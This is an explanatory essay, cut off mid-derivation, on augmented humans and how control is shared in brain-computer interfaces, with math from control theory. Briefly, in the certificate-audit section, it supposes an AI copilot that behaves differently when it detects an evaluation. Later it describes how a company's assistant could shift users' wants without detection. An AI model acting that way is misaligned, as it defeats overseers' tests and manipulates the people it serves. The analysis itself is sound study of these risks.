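# Augmented humans and the control of intelligent systems coupled to human minds

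## Augmented people, coupled systems and what it means to be in control

Human augmentation means raising a person's abilities above their ordinary level, rather than restoring a function lost to illness or injury. Possible methods include software assistants, devices that read or stimulate the brain, genetic changes, and the emulation of whole brains on computers. Several of these join a person and a machine into a coupled system, in which each one's output changes what the other does next. It is not always obvious who is directing such a system, and many of the safety problems of augmentation result from this uncertainty.

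Some of the interest in augmentation comes from worry about artificial intelligence. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2023) survey the prospects and ethics of using AI to enhance people. They recount the entrepreneur Elon Musk's argument that AI will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it, but remark that how the merger would happen is much less clear. The AI company OpenAI is co-funding a start-up in the field, Merge Labs, according to *Wired for the future*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The opposing worry is that a close enough coupling between a person and an AI could remove the person whose control it should preserve.

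Erler and Müller count an intervention as enhancement if it improves someone's functioning beyond the normal, or gives them a capability that normal people lack. A COVID-19 vaccine meets the second criterion, as does an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by thought, although both have a medical purpose. A calculator does not count as enhancement, because it leaves its user's own arithmetic unchanged. Erler and Müller therefore add a wider term, intellectual augmentation, for anything that raises decision-making or mental performance above the normal, whether or not the person's own faculties change. The wider sense is the useful one for questions of control, because a person who relies on a machine can lose control of it without any change to their brain. However, evidence from devices that only restore a lost function applies to healthy people only by inference.

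### From assistants to emulation

Routes to augmentation differ in how closely they connect a person to what augments them. An AI assistant is the most distant, since it works through a screen or a voice and its user can in principle ignore it. Healthy people already rely on such assistants every day. When Erler and Müller wrote, the available examples were Siri and Alexa, diagnostic support for doctors and automated financial advice, and they judged the help these systems gave to be quite narrow. That description no longer fits the assistants of late 2026, which converse on almost any subject, write software and run errands through a user's own accounts. More closely connected designs are still hypothetical. In one, an adviser would monitor its user's body and mental states, then warn of a bias or recommend a course of action.

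Some brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) record brain activity, and software called a decoder turns the recording into commands for a machine. Wearable versions record through the scalp, and companies sell some of them to healthy people as concentration aids. Implanted versions get a clearer signal but require surgery. China has cleared one for sale, and others are in trials with people with conditions such as paralysis.

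Stimulation devices send signals into the brain. Deep brain stimulation, which delivers small pulses through an implanted electrode, is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. Some epilepsy implants work in a closed loop, in which they record brain activity, detect the start of a seizure, respond with a pulse and measure again. Healthy people can use devices that pass mild currents through the scalp. Erler and Müller report that these currents have a good safety record in studies, but that questions about long-term use remain open. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that a stroke patient has used a single implant from the German firm CorTec both for therapeutic stimulation and to control a computer, which the firm's chief executive believes is a first.

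Biological and genetic enhancement needs no device, but the alteration becomes part of the person, who cannot remove it. Its current uses are modest. Some healthy people take prescription stimulants to concentrate, and doctors use gene editing to treat inherited blood disease, which restores normal function rather than enhancing it. Nobody has shown that changing an adult's genes can make them more intelligent.

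Brain emulation, which remains a proposal, would remove the separation between mind and machine entirely, since the mind would itself be a program. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and an emulation would need more than a wiring diagram.

### Brain implants in late 2026

Researchers have tested brain-reading implants in people since the late 1990s. Musk's company Neuralink came late to the field, announcing in May 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first study in people (Fortune, 2023). By December 2024, brain-computer interfaces had helped severely disabled trial participants communicate and use robotic limbs but were not yet on the market, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), an assessment by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

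China's medical regulator changed that on 13 March 2026, when it approved NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle for people aged 18 to 60 whose neck injuries have left them unable to grasp objects. A coin-sized unit sits in the skull, with electrodes on the brain's outer membrane rather than in the brain tissue, and the decoded signals drive a robotic glove. *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026), in China Daily, reports the company's claim that all 36 trial participants improved in grasping. Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *ICYMI*, reports that one patient used the device at home over nine months for eating, drinking and moving objects, and calls NEO the first BCI approved for commercial use in any country. That claim holds for implants that read the brain to work a machine, since deep brain stimulators have been on sale for decades. The Chinese state also moved fast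 on payment, and NEO had a reimbursement code within 48 hours (Platt, 2026, *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*).

Neuralink is a stage behind. On 25 November 2026 it announced FDA approval for a pivotal trial called LINK, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The company reports "30+ participants" so far. People with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible for the trial. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not specify how many people will take part or for how long, and that the implant remains investigational.

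The NEO trials and Neuralink's studies together include about seventy people, all of them patients, which is thin evidence even on safety. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published studies and found small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. The review does not conclude that any type of implant is generally safe. Many implants also fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or the battery gives out, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a briefing for American policymakers by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

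There is even less on augmentation itself. In November 2026 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations released a report on the governance of augmentative BCIs. They found that no BCI on the market has shown robust augmentation beyond normal human ability in real use. According to *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), a commentary by the company Nexithon Technologies, the work behind the report included nine interviews with researchers and company staff and a workshop that went through seven scenarios. So the finding looks more like expert judgement than a test of devices, though a single well-documented product would be enough to overturn it. The same experts give no dates for future advances, but they expect the first real gains in the control of external devices, followed by speech decoding without surgery. They expect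 new senses to take longer, and think that enhanced thought or mood will have to wait for deeper neuroscience.

Erler and Müller describe the use of BCIs for intellectual augmentation as already a reality. Their examples are mostly headbands that record through the scalp, including one that some Chinese schools tried out to track pupils' attention, and they report doubts about whether such headsets measure attention reliably. People already wear BCIs in the hope of augmentation, but nobody has yet shown that the devices augment them. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, also discusses implants that would enhance cognition as a prospect. Claims about augmented people with implants therefore rest on evidence from patients, theory or analogy, while claims about people who rely on AI assistants can draw on direct observation.

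### Principals and agents

Economists and lawyers speak of a principal-agent relation when one party, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act on their behalf. For example, a woman who sells her flat through an estate agent wants the best price. He earns 2 per cent of the sale price, so another £10,000 brings her £9,800 and him £200, and he may well prefer a quick sale to a higher price. He also knows the market better than she does, and she sees little of his work. She still has control, because the wish to sell is hers, she can ask why he recommends an offer, and she can refuse the offer or dismiss him. If she tells him to hide a damp wall, the buyer can sue her.

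Someone who hands a task to an AI assistant is in roughly the same position as the seller with her estate agent. The assistant earns no commission, but its maker may have its own interests. Erler and Müller consider a company that programs an adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. Close coupling complicates the relation further. If an estate agent steadied the seller's hand whenever she hesitated over a signature, and could also make her feel a little keener to move, her name on the contract would no longer show whose decision it was.

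None of this makes delegation a loss of control in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat control as the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. People who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki have whole civilisations in mind, but the same test fits one person and one device. They also write the difference between what AI can do and what people can control as a gap that changes over time:

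$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand, but it helps show what is uncertain about Musk's proposal. Augmentation is a bet that more capable people will raise the second term. A more capable machine inside the coupled system also raises the first term, so the gap can widen even while the person improves.

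### Four conditions for an accountable principal

An accountable principal is a person who directs a system and can properly answer for what it does. As a working definition, the person has to meet four conditions:

1. Their wants are their own. Nobody forms wants in isolation, so the condition cannot ask for that. It rules out wants that the system, or the company behind it, has produced without the person's knowledge, and that the person would disown on learning where they came from.

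2. They can understand what the system does. The seller need not know property law, and the user of an implant need not read the decoder's code. They need to foresee roughly what the system will do with an instruction, and to notice when it has done something else. Erler and Müller want AI advisers to give a detailed justification for every recommendation, and they admit that the design of AI systems may make this hard.

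3. They can stop or redirect it in time. The time available depends on the task: days for the sale of a flat, a fraction of a second for a robotic glove closing on a hot cup. The cost of stopping matters as well, because someone who speaks through an implant can switch it off only by falling silent. And the choice may lie with others. GAO heard from experts that some trial participants had their implants taken out because there was no money or medical support after the trial.

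4. Others can hold them to answer. Somebody has to be able to trace the action to the person, ask for reasons and impose a consequence. Erler and Müller raise an awkward case, a harmful command that a recording traces to the user's brain but that an automatic thought may have set off. The recording would establish where the command began and leave open how far to blame the user.

These conditions come in degrees, and they apply to a combination of person, system and task. A woman may be an accountable principal when an assistant drafts her letters but fall well short of that when the same assistant trades her shares overnight.

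Few drivers understand the software in their brakes, but we still consider them in control of their cars. They can predict what the brakes will do and rely on safety testing for the parts they cannot inspect. An assistant that handles open-ended requests is much harder to predict, so understanding it may matter more for control.

The requirement that a person's wants be their own is the most open to dispute, and a definition of control without it would be easier to apply. But that definition would count someone as in control even if their device had made them content with whatever it did. They might understand the system, have a working off switch and be fully answerable in law, yet never want to use the switch. The answerability requirement protects everyone else, because a person with settled wants and full command of a powerful system is still dangerous if nobody can hold them to account.

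Control can fail in three ways. When a person and a machine are coupled, the machine can determine what they do together. Augmentation can change what the person wants or how they judge. An augmented person can also become too capable for others to restrain.

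## How a brain-computer interface shares control with its user

A person who moves a cursor or writes a sentence through a brain-computer interface supplies only part of the final command. The software and the people who designed the system supply the rest. The designers decided where to place the electrodes, which parts of the signal to keep and what the device should assume when the signal is unclear. Following one command from start to finish shows where the machine could come to determine what it and the user do together. The evidence comes from patients with implants and short laboratory studies with wearable sensors.

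### From an intention to a sentence

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such chain. The study involved four people whom ALS or a stroke had left unable to speak intelligibly. Three of them used implants to produce sentences by inner speech, which means saying the words in their heads without trying to move their mouths. Suppose one of them wants to say "I need good music", an example from the study.

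The electrodes miss most of what is in the person's mind. Surgeons had placed small grids of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the motor cortex, the region that drives the muscles. The grids pick up signals from some of the cells involved in forming the words, but not the person's reason for wanting music. What they pick up depends heavily on where they are placed. In one participant, grids in an area that controls the hand carried no reliable trace of speech. A cap of electrodes on the scalp loses much more, because the skull blurs the signal.

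The software samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Feature extraction then reduces every 10 or 20 milliseconds of samples from an electrode to two values: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly counts nearby cells firing, and how much power the signal had. This discards information about which cells fired. The researchers also subtracted the average level of activity from each block of trials, because recordings drift over a session, but this can remove real information too. Kunz and colleagues could not tell whether overall activity differed between inner speech and attempted speech until they mixed both kinds of trial within a block.

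The decoder, a neural network, turns these numbers into probabilities for 39 speech sounds and for silence. Researchers trained it on sessions in which they showed participants sentences to say inwardly or attempt aloud. A language model then searches for the most likely words. The researchers built this model from a large collection of web text and a dictionary of 125,000 words, so this step adds information that did not come from the user's brain. If the sounds are ambiguous, the system usually chooses a common phrase over a rare one, and it can never produce a word outside the dictionary.

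The choice of vocabulary made a large difference in one experiment, in which two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to use inner speech. When the researchers allowed the language model to produce only number words, the decoded numbers tended to rise during the trial, as they would if the person were counting. With the ordinary large vocabulary, a similar analysis yielded an average of only 0.45 number words for one participant and 2.0 for the other, although there were 10 to 20 shapes to count.

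According to information theory, processing a signal cannot increase what it reveals about its source, so no later step can recover what the electrodes missed. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* describes a similar practical limit on feedback, which can increase the system's information about the user's intention, but by less and less as that information approaches the capacity of the recording channel. A machine can still produce a better sentence than the signal alone would support by using knowledge from elsewhere. That knowledge may be wrong about what this user means today, even if it is right about people in general.

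Finally, the words appear on a screen, and the user can see whether they are right. In some sessions the software also retrained itself during use, treating the sentence the researchers had asked for as the correct answer, but outside the laboratory only the user knows what the intended sentence is.

With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got between 14 and 33 per cent of words wrong, depending on the participant. With the full dictionary, which two participants tried, the error rate ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. At those rates, a user would have to check every sentence, and someone with no other way to communicate might have to make corrections using the same unreliable system.

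### Speech that the user did not mean to send

An implant that can decode imagined sentences might also decode words the user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech looks like a weaker version of attempted speech in the motor cortex. In a test with seven words, where guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time, a simple classifier identified one participant's attempted words in 97.9 per cent of trials and her imagined words in 72.6 per cent. Decoders trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance.

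The researchers could decode some inner speech even when they had not asked for it. When one participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions, they could decode the arrows from her speech area, apparently because she was reciting the directions to herself. They could not do so when the task involved a single arrow, which she had no need to recite, although the hand movements were the same. This is still far from reading thoughts, and when participants thought freely about a favourite quotation or their morning routine, the output was mostly gibberish.

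One of the two safeguards the researchers tried is for devices that decode attempted speech. They trained the network to label inner speech as silence. This worked on recorded data without making attempted speech harder to decode, but they have not yet tested it in live use. Overall brain activity differs between trying to speak and only imagining it, which probably helps the network separate them.

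One study used an imagined password to control a device that decodes inner speech. The system showed nothing unless the user first said "chittychittybangbang" in her head, a phrase unlikely to come up by accident. One participant completed 80 trials, 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it. The system made one mistake, an accuracy of 98.75 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 93.23 to 99.97), so the true error rate could be almost 7 per cent. The trials also used only 50 ordinary words, and she was told when to think the password, whereas a person at home may talk to herself all day.

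The password lets the user control the interface's output but not its recording, because the software has to decode her inner speech continuously to detect the password.

### When the person and the machine disagree

Devices that move a wheelchair or a robotic arm often have sensors of their own, and their software can produce commands as well as interpret them. This is shared control. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, engineers have used it mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. In a simple version, the device carries out a weighted average of two commands:

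$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has direct control, and at 1 their command has no effect.

Suppose that the person commands +1, which means full speed to the right. The machine infers that the target is on the left and commands −1. If α is 0.6, the result is

$$u = 0.4 \times (+1) + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2$$

so the device moves slowly to the left, against the person's command. If +1 is the most that the person can send, trying harder will not help. They can only wait for the machine to revise its inference, or get somebody to lower α. The device would stand still with α at 0.5, and would move right at +0.4 with α at 0.3.

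If the machine had correctly inferred a target on the right, both commands would have been +1 and the device would have moved at +1 whatever the value of α. Successful movements therefore show very little about who is in control, because a device that always follows the user's command and one that would override it move identically until the two commands differ.

The person's command in the formula is the decoder's reading of what they want, which may be wrong. If the person wanted to go left and the decoder misread them, the machine's −1 corrected the error. The result is −0.2 whether or not the decoder was right. The machine's ability to correct such errors is a good reason for designers to use a high α when decoding is poor, but the identical result makes an unwanted override hard to recognise from the device's records.

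In 2025 Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a test of shared control in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recorded brain activity with a cap and converted it into movement with a neural network and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy data. They added AI copilots that inferred what the user was trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the four participants as three people without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. One task was to move a cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for half a second. The other was to make a robotic arm move four blocks to set positions on a table.

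All four participants were significantly faster with the copilots. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. His cursor performance was 3.9 times higher with the copilot, and the other participants' was 2.1 times higher, according to the media release in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The comparison was with the same interface without AI, so the result does not show that the three unimpaired participants could do more with the copilot than by hand.

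In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández thought that the copilot reduced the user's mental effort without taking control away, but cautioned that only one patient took part and that the tasks did not simulate daily life. His view of control is plausible for these tasks, in which the copilot's goal was likely to match the user's. But speed and completion do not measure control. A direct test would deliberately make the copilot infer the wrong target and count how often the user still reached the right one.

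Users may feel that they performed an assisted movement themselves. A common explanation in psychology is that people judge whether they caused an event partly by comparing what they expected with what they saw. If a cursor arrives roughly where and when its user expected, the user has little sign that a machine helped move it. When an unreliable interface moves the cursor the wrong way, users may blame their own poor signal.

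The user's feeling of having acted has limits, and people do seem to notice when a machine takes over a whole task. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier systems in which a detected mental state triggered a fully automatic movement. These did the task well, but users preferred more control. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, likewise think heavy automation reduces users' sense of empowerment, and they built a kitchen system with three levels of assistance. A small correction mid-movement is easier to miss, so the feeling of having acted is weak evidence about who steered the movement, and even weaker evidence about who should take the blame.

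### Two learners chasing each other

Many decoders keep learning because they have to adjust to recordings that change with fatigue, medication and the user's own strategy, as *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, explains. The user is learning too, often by trying whatever seems to make the device respond. This joint learning is called co-adaptation, and progress by either the user or the decoder changes what the other has to learn.

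Imagine that a cursor lands 10 centimetres to the left of its target. The user aims 10 centimetres further right on the next attempt. The decoder, retrained on the same miss, also shifts its output 10 centimetres to the right. The cursor now lands 10 centimetres too far to the right, both correct again, and the error flips from side to side without shrinking. People who meet in a corridor and keep stepping the same way have much the same problem. If the user corrects a fraction *a* of each error and the decoder a fraction *b*, then the next error is

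$$e_{t+1} = (1-a-b)\,e_t$$

In this simplified model, the error shrinks towards zero whenever *a* + *b* is between 0 and 2. If each learner corrects half of the error, the miss disappears in one step. If each corrects 120 per cent of it, a 10-centimetre miss grows to 14 centimetres and then to almost 20. If each corrects only a tenth, the miss still shrinks, but slowly, from 10 centimetres to 8 and then to 6.4.

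Real interfaces have many more dimensions and a lot of noise, but learning speed causes trouble there too. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that models of co-adaptation can become unstable when the user and the algorithm learn at mismatched rates. Retraining a decoder completely every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments let them build skill much as they would with a fixed decoder. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) points out that training a decoder too early can also hold users back, because the decoder usually starts from a beginner's imperfect signals.

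When the process does settle, the user may have done more of the adapting than they realise. The cursor in the example hits its target whenever the user's and the decoder's corrections add up to the right total, regardless of how much each contributes. Engineers can influence those contributions. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) treats the user and the decoder as players in a cooperative game. Each adapts to reduce a combination of error and effort, and they settle at an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone.

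In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues had 14 people follow a moving target with a cursor, using electrical signals from their forearm muscles rather than the brain, while the decoder adapted to them. The decoder's learning rate affected how well they did, and some rates disrupted the co-adaptation. When the researchers changed the penalty on the decoder's effort, a setting the users could not see, the users' own effort changed but their performance stayed the same.

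The research team presents this as an opportunity. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) quotes the engineer Sam Burden's example of a rehabilitation device that draws out muscle activity a therapist would find hard to ask for. A patient who has agreed to this would welcome it, but the same method would work just as well for a goal the user had not chosen.

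Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, questions how much the experiment reveals about the users. The researchers estimated each user's strategy by fitting a straight-line relation between what happened on the screen and what the muscles did. But when the decoder changes, the cursor visits different places, and the fitted relation can change even if the user's strategy has not. Waggoner also proves that two different users can produce identical estimates. In his example, one user follows a constant rule, while the other's rule keeps varying but the variations cancel out within each measurement period.

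The theorem means that data from ordinary use will not, in general, show whether the person or the decoder has changed. The 14 participants may still have adapted, and the effects on the combined system still hold. Waggoner suggests making small random changes to the decoder and watching how the user responds. A manufacturer could do this fairly easily, but a user who wonders whether their own habits have shifted has no such test.

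Researchers also disagree about how much co-adaptation can achieve. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, show that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can never outperform the best possible fixed decoder used by someone who has learned it perfectly. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) finds that co-adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder under mild assumptions. These results may be compatible, since designers seldom know the best fixed decoder in advance. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a six-hour experiment with 10 people in which accuracy rose by about 20 per cent. The system adapted in response to error signals, which the brain produces when a person notices a mistake. This design is attractive for control because the person's own judgement of the result guides the decoder.

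### When the device changes the brain it measures

A decoder can change the brain only indirectly, through the user's response to its output. A closed-loop stimulator, such as an epilepsy implant, changes the brain directly, so each new measurement it takes partly reflects its last stimulation.

In the simplest case, each cycle removes a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between the measured activity *x* and a target *r*:

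$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(r - x_t)$$

If *k* is 0.3, only about 17 per cent of the original gap remains after five cycles. Wherever the activity started, it soon settles near the level chosen by the person who set *r*. Real brains have dynamics of their own and may resist or overshoot, but the equation still shows why the choice of target is so important. People can easily agree on a target for epilepsy, because the patient wants no seizures, but agreeing on one for mood or attention is much harder.

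Stimulation also makes the record difficult to interpret. If a device detects what looks like the start of a seizure and sends a pulse, and no seizure follows, the pulse may have prevented one or the detection may have been a false alarm. To find out how often each happens, doctors would have to withhold some pulses at random, which patients may reasonably refuse. A user can see a cursor move the wrong way, but may not be able to judge reliably how stimulation has changed their mood.

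Some healthy people already use closed loops, although without implants. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) cite two headbands, sold as sleep aids, that monitor brain activity through the scalp and respond with sound. They propose that AI systems connected to the brain should owe their users legal duties of loyalty. They worry that future systems could act within milliseconds to steer a choice before the person was aware of it, and that users would have no way to check how the software read their signals. But they acknowledge that current headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress, so the scenario remains a prediction.

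Kozai (2026), in *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, doubts that present methods could control anyone's mind. He compares stimulation to putting a charge on all the wiring in an office building, so that everyone notices something but nobody receives a message. When researchers stimulate the brain area that handles touch in the hand, a participant may feel buzzing from one electrode, tapping from the next and cooling from another, and the researchers can find out which only by asking. Getting one electrode to produce one artificial sensation can take months.

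This is a strong argument that no one can write a particular thought or belief into a brain with today's electrodes, but a weaker argument against cruder kinds of influence. Deep brain stimulation relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease without conveying any message, and a device that made someone generally calmer or more eager would not need to convey one either.

### A certificate that passed while the decoder failed

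Users who cannot check a decoder themselves have to rely on somebody else's tests. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) found that one kind of mathematical guarantee could hold while the decoder gave mostly wrong answers.

The certificate concerned how far a decoder's output can move when its input changes slightly. For a decoder *m*, an input *x* and a disturbance δ no larger than ε, it states that

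$$\|m(x+\delta) - m(x)\| \le L\varepsilon$$

where *L* is a limit on the decoder's sensitivity, calculated from its layers. Suppose that *L* is 100 and ε is 0.25, so that the scores the decoder gives to its options can move by up to 25. If "left hand" is ahead of "right hand" by only 2 points, a small disturbance could reverse the answer without breaking the guarantee. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show the flaw. The certificate limits movement in the scores and does not establish that the answer stays correct.

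Bindra tested this on public scalp recordings from nine people who had imagined four kinds of movement. Bindra trained the main decoder, a small neural network called EEGNet, on one session from each person and tested it on another. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time on clean recordings, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Bindra then searched for the small changes to the processed signals that would most damage accuracy. When the size of the changes was limited to 0.25, a moderate level, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points to about 34 per cent. At a limit of 0.5, it fell to about 17 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The certificate passed for all nine people at every level.

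Two older decoding methods, which had no certificate, lost 33.5 and 24.4 points of accuracy under the same moderate attack. Even without an attacker, strong random noise lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 30.9 points, and losing some recording channels also reduced accuracy severely.

The result is less damaging to certification in general than the title suggests. Bindra also applied a stricter check, which counts an answer as safe only if its lead is too large for the permitted movement to overturn. That check certified no answers at any level of disturbance above zero, so a regulator who asked for it would have learned, correctly, that the decoder had no proven protection. Bindra acknowledges that the limit on sensitivity was very loose and that tighter methods might do better. The tests also used stored recordings, so no user was present to notice a mistake and try again.

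The audit also found that software can retain information its task does not require. Bindra trained a network to recognise emotions from the brain recordings of 15 people, then checked whether they could also be identified from its internal data. Using data from a session that Bindra had kept out of the training, a simple classifier picked the right person 48.1 per cent of the time, against 6.7 per cent for guessing.

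Bindra describes the failed certificate as an analogue of deceptive alignment, the concern that an AI system might behave well during tests while pursuing a different aim. He also says that these decoders are not strategic agents, which limits the comparison. EEGNet cannot recognise a test or decide when to fail. Its weakness does not change during testing, so a better test will find it, as Bindra's did. An AI copilot capable of planning might behave differently when it detected an evaluation, and a better test of the same kind might then find nothing.

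## Tests from control theory: what can be steered and what can be observed

A test of a decoder covers only one part of a coupled system. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has tests for the whole system, which matter to anyone who wants to correct it from outside. A system is controllable if the available inputs can move it from any state to any other. It is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. Most of the results are theorems, so they hold for every system that meets their assumptions, but it is hard to know whether a person coupled to a machine meets them. The brain data come mainly from scans of healthy volunteers, none of whom were augmented.

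### Kalman's rank test

The tests are simplest for a linear system, in which twice the cause always has twice the effect:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

Here the state *x*(*t*) is a list of *n* numbers describing the system at step *t*, and *u*(*t*) is the input. The matrix *A* determines how the present state affects the next one, and *B* determines which parts of the state the input affects directly.

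An input may reach some parts of the system only through others. Its immediate effect is *B*. One step later *A* has turned that into *AB*, and a step after that into *A*²*B*. The test named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán puts these effects side by side. The system is controllable exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,B \;\; AB \;\; A^2B \;\cdots\; A^{n-1}B\,] = n$$

The rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. The test requires that the inputs can push the system, directly or indirectly, in every direction in which its state can vary. For each input, *n* columns are enough, because later effects are always combinations of earlier ones.

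The test for observability mirrors the one for controllability. If a supervisor sees only the measurements *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*), the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

### A supervisor who can influence only the person

Suppose that a coupled system has just two states, each squeezed into a single number. State 1 is what the machine has learned, and state 2 is what the person wants. An outside supervisor, perhaps a doctor or an employer, can influence only the person:

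$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

With numbers chosen only for illustration, at each step the machine keeps nine-tenths of its state, and the person keeps eight-tenths of theirs and adds two-tenths of the machine's.

Multiplying out gives *AB* = (0, 0.8). Both columns have a zero in the machine's row, so the rank is 1 and nothing the supervisor does can affect the machine. How much this matters depends on the 0.9. A machine state of 1 fades by itself to about 0.35 after ten steps, so the supervisor can wait. If the number were 1.1, the state would grow to about 2.6 in ten steps, and the supervisor could not stop it.

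A supervisor who observes only the person could still see it happening. Here *C* = (0, 1) and *CA* = (0.2, 0.8) are independent, so the system is observable. If the person's state goes from 0 to 0.2 without any input, the machine's state must have been 1. Someone who observed only the machine would learn nothing about what the person wants, because the person does not affect the machine.

Now let the person influence the machine with a weight of 0.1, by replacing the 0 in *A*. Then *AB* = (0.1, 0.8), the rank is 2, and the system is controllable. Suppose that both states start at 0 and the supervisor wants to move the machine's state to 1 in two steps, with the person back at 0 at the end. After two steps the states are

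$$x_1(2) = 0.1\,u(0), \qquad x_2(2) = 0.8\,u(0) + u(1)$$

so the supervisor needs inputs of 10 and then −8. In between, the person's state is at 10. At a weight of 0.01 the inputs are 100 and −80. The rank is 2 in both cases, but the second plan requires the supervisor to move what a person wants a hundred times as far as the machine's state is meant to go, then almost all the way back. A system can be controllable on paper and not in practice.

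A supervisor who allows more time can change the person's state less. At a weight of 0.01, keeping the person's state at 10 would bring the machine nine-tenths of the way to 1 in about 22 steps. That is still a large and lasting change to the person for a small change in the machine.

Engineers often measure effort as the sum of the squared inputs, which they call control energy. The two plans take 164 and 16,400. For a system of any size, the controllability Gramian collects the effects of inputs over *T* steps:

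$$W = \sum_{m=0}^{T-1} A^m B B^{\mathsf T} (A^{\mathsf T})^m$$

If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of *W*, reaching the hardest state at distance 1 takes an energy of 1/λ. In the example, λ falls from about 0.006 to 0.00006. Some states cannot be reached at all when λ is zero, or for most purposes when it is tiny. Observation has the same weakness. At a weight of 0.01, an error of 0.01 in one reading of the machine could become an error of 1 in the estimate of what the person wants.

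The result changes if someone can adjust the machine instead. With *B* = (1, 0), the original system is controllable even though the person has no influence on the machine. Inputs of 5 and −4.5 move the person's state by 1 and return the machine to its original state. A company that updates an assistant may be in this position if the assistant influences its users. The company could shift what users want with less effort than an outside supervisor would need to shift the machine, and anyone who checked the machine afterwards would find it unchanged.

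### Variety, models and information

The rank test assumes that the supervisor can choose the right input. Other theorems concern what the supervisor needs to choose it.

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of regulation in animals and machines), stated the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces *D* different disturbances and, for any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. A regulator with *R* responses then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 kinds of error and three corrections, at least four outcomes remain possible, and reducing them to one takes at least 12 corrections.

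A person with fewer options than the machine they supervise can still control it with an off switch, although the law seems to rule this out. The switch breaks the law's main assumption because it leads to the same outcome, a stopped machine, whatever the disturbance. The user then loses whatever the machine was doing for them. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not how good they are, so the four that remain may all be acceptable.

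In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", nobody could control a machine they did not understand. The theorem itself is much weaker. A regulator sees the system's state *S* and chooses a response *R*, and the two together fix the outcome *Z*. A good regulator makes *Z* as predictable as possible, which in information theory means minimising its entropy, *H*(*Z*). A regulator that met the same state with responses leading to different outcomes could do better by settling on one of them. The best regulators therefore have no use for such mixtures, and the simplest of the best give one fixed response to each state:

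$$R = h(S)$$

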